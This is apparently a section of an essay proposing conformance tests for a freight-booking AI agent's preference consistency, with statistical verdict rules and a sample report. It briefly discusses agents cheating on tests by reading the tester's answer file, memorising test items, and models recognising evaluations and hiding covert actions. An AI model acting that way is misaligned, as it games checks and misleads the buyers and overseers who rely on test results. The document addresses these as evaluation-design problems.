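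ETSI's *Vocabulary of terms used in communication protocols conformance testing* (1993) gives two useful rules for writing test cases. A test case should assign a verdict to every outcome that a tester might observe, so the standard has to state which verdict applies if the agent replies "neither". Each test case should also be able to run in isolation, starting and finishing in an idle state, which for a language model means using a fresh session.

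### Levels and claims

Buyers will not all want the same axioms, so the standard could have three levels, each of which includes the one before it:

| Level | What it requires | An agent that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordering | No paid cycles (R1), agreement between versions of a question (R5) and avoidance of pointless fees (R6) | One that cannot rank air against rail |
| 2. Complete ranking | Level 1, plus a clear choice after one of two tied options improves (R4) | One with Allais preferences |
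| 3. Expected utility | Level 2, plus independence (R2) | One that refuses every risk of loss |

At level 1, a choice should count as a preference only if the agent makes it at least 95% of the time. An agent that cannot rank two offers still has to pick one, and a bare majority might reflect only habit. From level 2 on, any clear majority counts. The last agent in the table passes because no level requires continuity, which a finite test cannot refute.

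An agent that satisfies independence but has deliberate gaps in its preferences can never get past level 1 of a ladder like this. Writers who expect many such agents could instead let developers claim requirements one by one. Telecommunications suppliers already do this in a form called an implementation conformance statement, for which ITU (1995) has a separate recommendation. According to ETSI, testers check every mandatory capability but only the optional ones that the supplier has claimed.

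The supplier also provides extra information the laboratory needs to run the tests. For a learned agent, this should include the model version, instructions, memory, tools and sampling settings. The developer should submit both forms before the test. If it lowers its claim after seeing the results, the report should give the original claim too.

### From a count to a verdict

Suppose the tester draws 300 triples and the freight agent violates R1 in 4 of them, or 1.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.4%. The agent passes if the whole interval is below the threshold and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. Here, the agent passes at a threshold of 5%, but the verdict is inconclusive at 1%.

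| Violations in 300 triples | 95% interval | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 1.2% | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 4 | 0.4% to 3.4% | Pass | Inconclusive |
| 8 | 1.2% to 5.2% | Inconclusive | Fail |
| 24 | 5.2% to 11.7% | Fail | Fail |

An agent with no violations in 300 triples does not pass at 1% under this rule, which uses a two-sided interval. It would need at least 368 triples without a violation. If the tester instead calculated only an upper limit and put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, the limit for 300 triples would be just below 1% and the agent would pass. The standard therefore has to specify which calculation to use.

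The count depends on what the tester accepts as a violation. If an agent has clear majorities on two pairs of a triple and is tied on the third, chance will produce an apparent cycle up to 5% of the time. The tester can repeat every apparent cycle in fresh sessions and count only those that recur, which reduces the risk to about 0.25%. This makes weak cycles easier to miss. With 200 repetitions per pair, a cycle of 60% majorities would appear in both runs only about 40% of the time, so the interval describes cycles strong enough for this procedure to detect.

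ETSI defines "repeatability" as getting the same verdict when a test is run again under the same conditions. A statistical test can't guarantee that. An agent with a true violation rate of 2.5% has slightly more than an even chance of passing at 5%, so two laboratories would give it different verdicts about half the time. But almost every disagreement would be between a pass and an inconclusive verdict. Even an agent with a true rate of exactly 5% would pass only 1.6% of the time and fail 1.7% of the time.

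A level usually has several requirements. An agent should pass the level only if it passes all of them, and failing any one is enough to fail the level. Under this rule, adding requirements makes a false fail more likely, but not a false pass. If five requirements each have a 2.5% chance of a false fail, the chance of at least one false fail can be as high as 12.5%. The writers of the standard can compensate by using wider intervals for fails.

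### Who should set the threshold

Aler Tubella and colleagues mention 80% and 90% as possible cut-offs for following a policy consistently, but they propose a different definition, under which similar inputs should produce outputs with the same relevant property. This fits R5 well, since two wordings of one offer are as similar as inputs can be. But the definition still needs a number. In their film example, someone has to decide how close two films' keywords must be for the films to count as similar.

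The tester can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of violations with the cost of testing. Suppose the company books 10,000 shipments a year, the tester draws triples from carriers' real offers, and every booking affected by a cycle costs $20. A violation rate of 5% would then cost about $10,000 a year, and a rate of 1% about $2,000. Confirming the lower rate takes a larger test. With 3,000 triples, an agent would pass at the 1% threshold if it had no more than 19 violations, and an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would pass about 88% of the time. That test needs 1.8 million answers, not counting the repeats of apparent cycles. The answers would cost $1,800 at a tenth of a cent each, so this company should probably choose the stricter threshold.

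The buyer should choose the threshold, preferably from a short list in the standard, because the buyer bears the losses. The developer would be tempted to choose the loosest one, and the laboratory often works for the developer. The buyer must choose before the test. The report should still give the full interval so that another buyer can reach a verdict using a different threshold.

A rate is the wrong measure for some violations, such as a cycle that a broker can exploit repeatedly or a fee paid for a guaranteed loss. For these, the standard can require a fail after a single confirmed violation. A precedent is ISO/IEC's 1995 guidance for software-testing laboratories (excerpted by technickenormy.cz, a Czech seller of standards), which lets a test suite divide fails into classes, such as severe nonconformance and invalid behaviour that still satisfied the purpose of the test.

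### Runs that do not count

ETSI distinguishes a fail from a "test case error", in which the fault lies in the test, and from an "abnormal termination", in which the test system stops a test case early. A learned agent can also refuse a question or cheat. The standard could use these rules:

- If a question is faulty, for example because its probabilities add up to 1.1, the tester corrects it, runs it again and records both versions.
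- If the test system stops early, the tester starts again in a fresh session.
- If the agent refuses or gives an unusable answer, the tester does not replace the question. The tester works out the verdict twice, counting every unanswered triple first as consistent and then as a violation. If the two verdicts differ, the result is inconclusive.
- If the agent gets its answer by forbidden means, such as opening the tester's file of its earlier answers, the case counts as a violation.

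With 4 violations and 3 unanswered triples, the count is between 4 and 7, so the agent passes at 5% either way. A fourth unanswered triple would raise the upper figure to 8 and make the verdict inconclusive.

Rules like these can matter more than sample size. Suppose the agent has 4 violations in 300 triples and cheated on another 20. If cheating counts as a violation, the agent has 24 violations and fails at 5%. If the tester discards the 20 triples, the agent has 4 violations in 280 and passes. A tester who chose between these rules after seeing the data could therefore choose the verdict. The last rule above, which counts cheating as a violation, is debatable, since cheating on a question about air and rail does not reveal a cyclic preference. But discarding those runs would reward an agent for cheating on the questions where it would otherwise contradict itself.

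### A sample report

The following report uses invented figures.

> The agent under test is version 2.3 of the freight agent, run with the company's usual instructions, no memory between shipments, no tools and a temperature of 0.7. Before the test, the company claimed level 3 with a threshold of 5%. There were no previous attempts with this version. A generator produced the questions after the company submitted its claim, and all offers fall within the published outcome list.

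| Requirement | Cases | Violations | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, no paid cycles | 300 triples | 4 | 0.4% to 3.4% | Pass |
| R2, independence | 300 pairs of questions | 8 | 1.2% to 5.2% | Inconclusive |
| R4, complete ranking | 80 near-ties | 0 | 0% to 4.5% | Pass |
| R5, agreement between versions | 300 pairs of offers, six versions each | 7 | 0.9% to 4.7% | Pass |
| R6, pointless fees | All 66 lotteries | 0 | Not needed | Pass |

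> The agent passes at level 2, and the result at level 3 is inconclusive. Two triples under R1 went unanswered, but counting both as violations would not change the verdict. There were no severe violations, as the agent turned down every offer to pay extra for a certain loss. Among the controls, the agent that tosses a coin once for each pair and sticks to the result failed R1, the agent that always picks the first offer failed R5, and the indifferent agent failed R6. A simulated expected-utility maximizer with random errors passed everything. The tests did not cover whether the agent's bookings are good for the company, offers with unknown probabilities, or any other configuration. The verdict expires after 12 months, or sooner if the configuration changes.

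The laboratory should keep a full record of questions and answers with the report. ETSI calls this a conformance log, and it must be detailed enough for someone else to check how the tester assigned each verdict. For a violation of independence, the log could include the certificate from the linear program.

This company cannot claim level 3, but its agent has not failed it either. A larger test of R2 would probably settle the question. With 1,000 pairs of questions, the agent could have up to 36 violations and still pass. If its true violation rate is 2.7%, as the first test suggests, it would pass about 97% of the time. The company should fix the size of the second test in advance rather than continue testing until the interval falls below 5%.

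An assessor can be the developer (the first party), the buyer (the second party) or an independent body (the third party), in the terms used by BSI, the British standards organization. ETSI calls a supplier's own statement a declaration of conformity and discourages the term "self-certification", because certification should involve a third party. According to the international definition reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, part of the documentation of a European data project, a statement of conformity of either kind does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

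### Training to the test

Once the standard is public, developers will train their agents to meet it. Andrews proposes something similar, using his measures of inconsistency as penalties during training as well as scores afterwards. The training has worked if an agent penalized for contradictions on some questions becomes consistent on others. It would be odd to mark an agent down for learning consistency from the standard, since consistency is the standard's purpose.

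There is some evidence that such gains can spread. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on the predictions of a model that follows Bayes' rule for updating probabilities, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast events and found that their forecasts also contradicted each other less, though the training did not directly target consistency. Both results concern probabilities, so a separate experiment would be needed to show that training on preferences between some lotteries makes an agent consistent about very different ones. Training can also make consistency worse. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a model with penalties for cycles and other faults, one version scored lower on transitivity than the original.

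An agent could overfit to a short list. A developer could train the freight agent on all 2,145 pairs from the 66 lotteries until it had memorized one ranking. The agent would then never produce a cycle on that list, but it might on offers outside it, such as those with an 85% chance of arriving on time. Whether this matters depends on the scope. An agent that is consistent only about freight is good enough for a freight company, as long as the test questions resemble the agent's real work.

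Preferences can be consistent and still bad, so the penalties might also teach the agent to always choose the smaller chance of loss, whatever the delay or the fee. Andrews intends the penalties to supplement other training signals. A company that uses the penalties should compare the quality of its bookings before and after introducing them.

The best protection against memorized answers is to publish the requirements and keep the questions secret until after the test. This fits existing practice. According to the 1995 guidance, test cases for software are usually separate from the standards that contain the requirements. The laboratory could write a program that generates questions, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the program before the test, and release the questions afterwards. The company could then confirm that nobody changed the program after seeing the agent's answers. Questions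 that have become public should not count in later tests.

If a second model writes the questions, as Andrews suggests, ordinary software should check them. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend letting a model draft specifications but not validate them. For freight offers, the software can check that probabilities add up to 1, that every outcome is on the list, and that each mixture is correct.

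Reporting results separately for unfamiliar routes and cargoes can help reveal overfitting. Suppose the agent has 4 violations in 300 familiar triples and 24 in 300 unfamiliar ones. The confidence intervals, 0.4% to 3.4% and 5.2% to 11.7%, do not overlap, so the agent is less consistent on unfamiliar offers. Overfitting is a likely cause, although unfamiliar offers may simply be harder.

### Agents that recognize a test

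Secret questions don't help if the agent can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently at work. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes recognize evaluations and, when they do, take fewer covert actions, meaning actions they hide from the people in charge of them. A freight agent can also behave differently in tests and at work without hiding anything. If all its training against contradictions used tidy lists of probabilities, it may be consistent when given such lists but contradict itself when working from a carrier's rambling email.

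Testers can make the questions resemble the agent's normal work by taking the company's real messages and changing only the offers. If the agent writes out its reasoning, they can also compare the violation rate in runs where it mentions being tested with the rate in other runs. This comparison is only suggestive, because an agent may recognize a test without mentioning it, and some questions look more artificial than others.

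Real bookings provide a better check because the agent had no reason to treat them as a test. The linear program for a whole record needs only offers and choices, so a tester can apply it to the company's log of past shipments. As with any questionnaire, the tester should check the log's power to detect random choice. If some choices contradict each other, the tester should present the same offers to the agent again before counting a violation.

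### Testing again after each update

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a group of terms for surveillance, the stage after the original decision, and newly defines "expiry" and "restoration". Learned agents need this stage more than most products do, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything the user sees. The old verdict should stop being valid whenever the agent gets a new model version, new instructions, a new tool or a different temperature.

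The standard will also need updating. Zheng and colleagues argue that specifications for components that contain foundation models should be versioned documents that change with the model, its training data and the conditions of use. A company that starts to carry medicines, for example, might add "spoiled" to the freight agent's outcome list. The old test results would not show how the agent ranks spoiled cargo against late cargo, so each report has to name the edition of the standard that the laboratory used.

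Frequent retesting gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. An agent with a true violation rate of 5% passes a single test of R1 only 1.6% of the time, but if the developer submits 20 slightly different versions and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is about 28%. ETSI defines a "negotiated exit", a point at which the laboratory and its client can agree to stop an assessment. Here, it would let a developer withdraw whenever early results looked bad. The standard should require laboratories to register every test before it starts and to list abandoned tests and earlier attempts in the final report.
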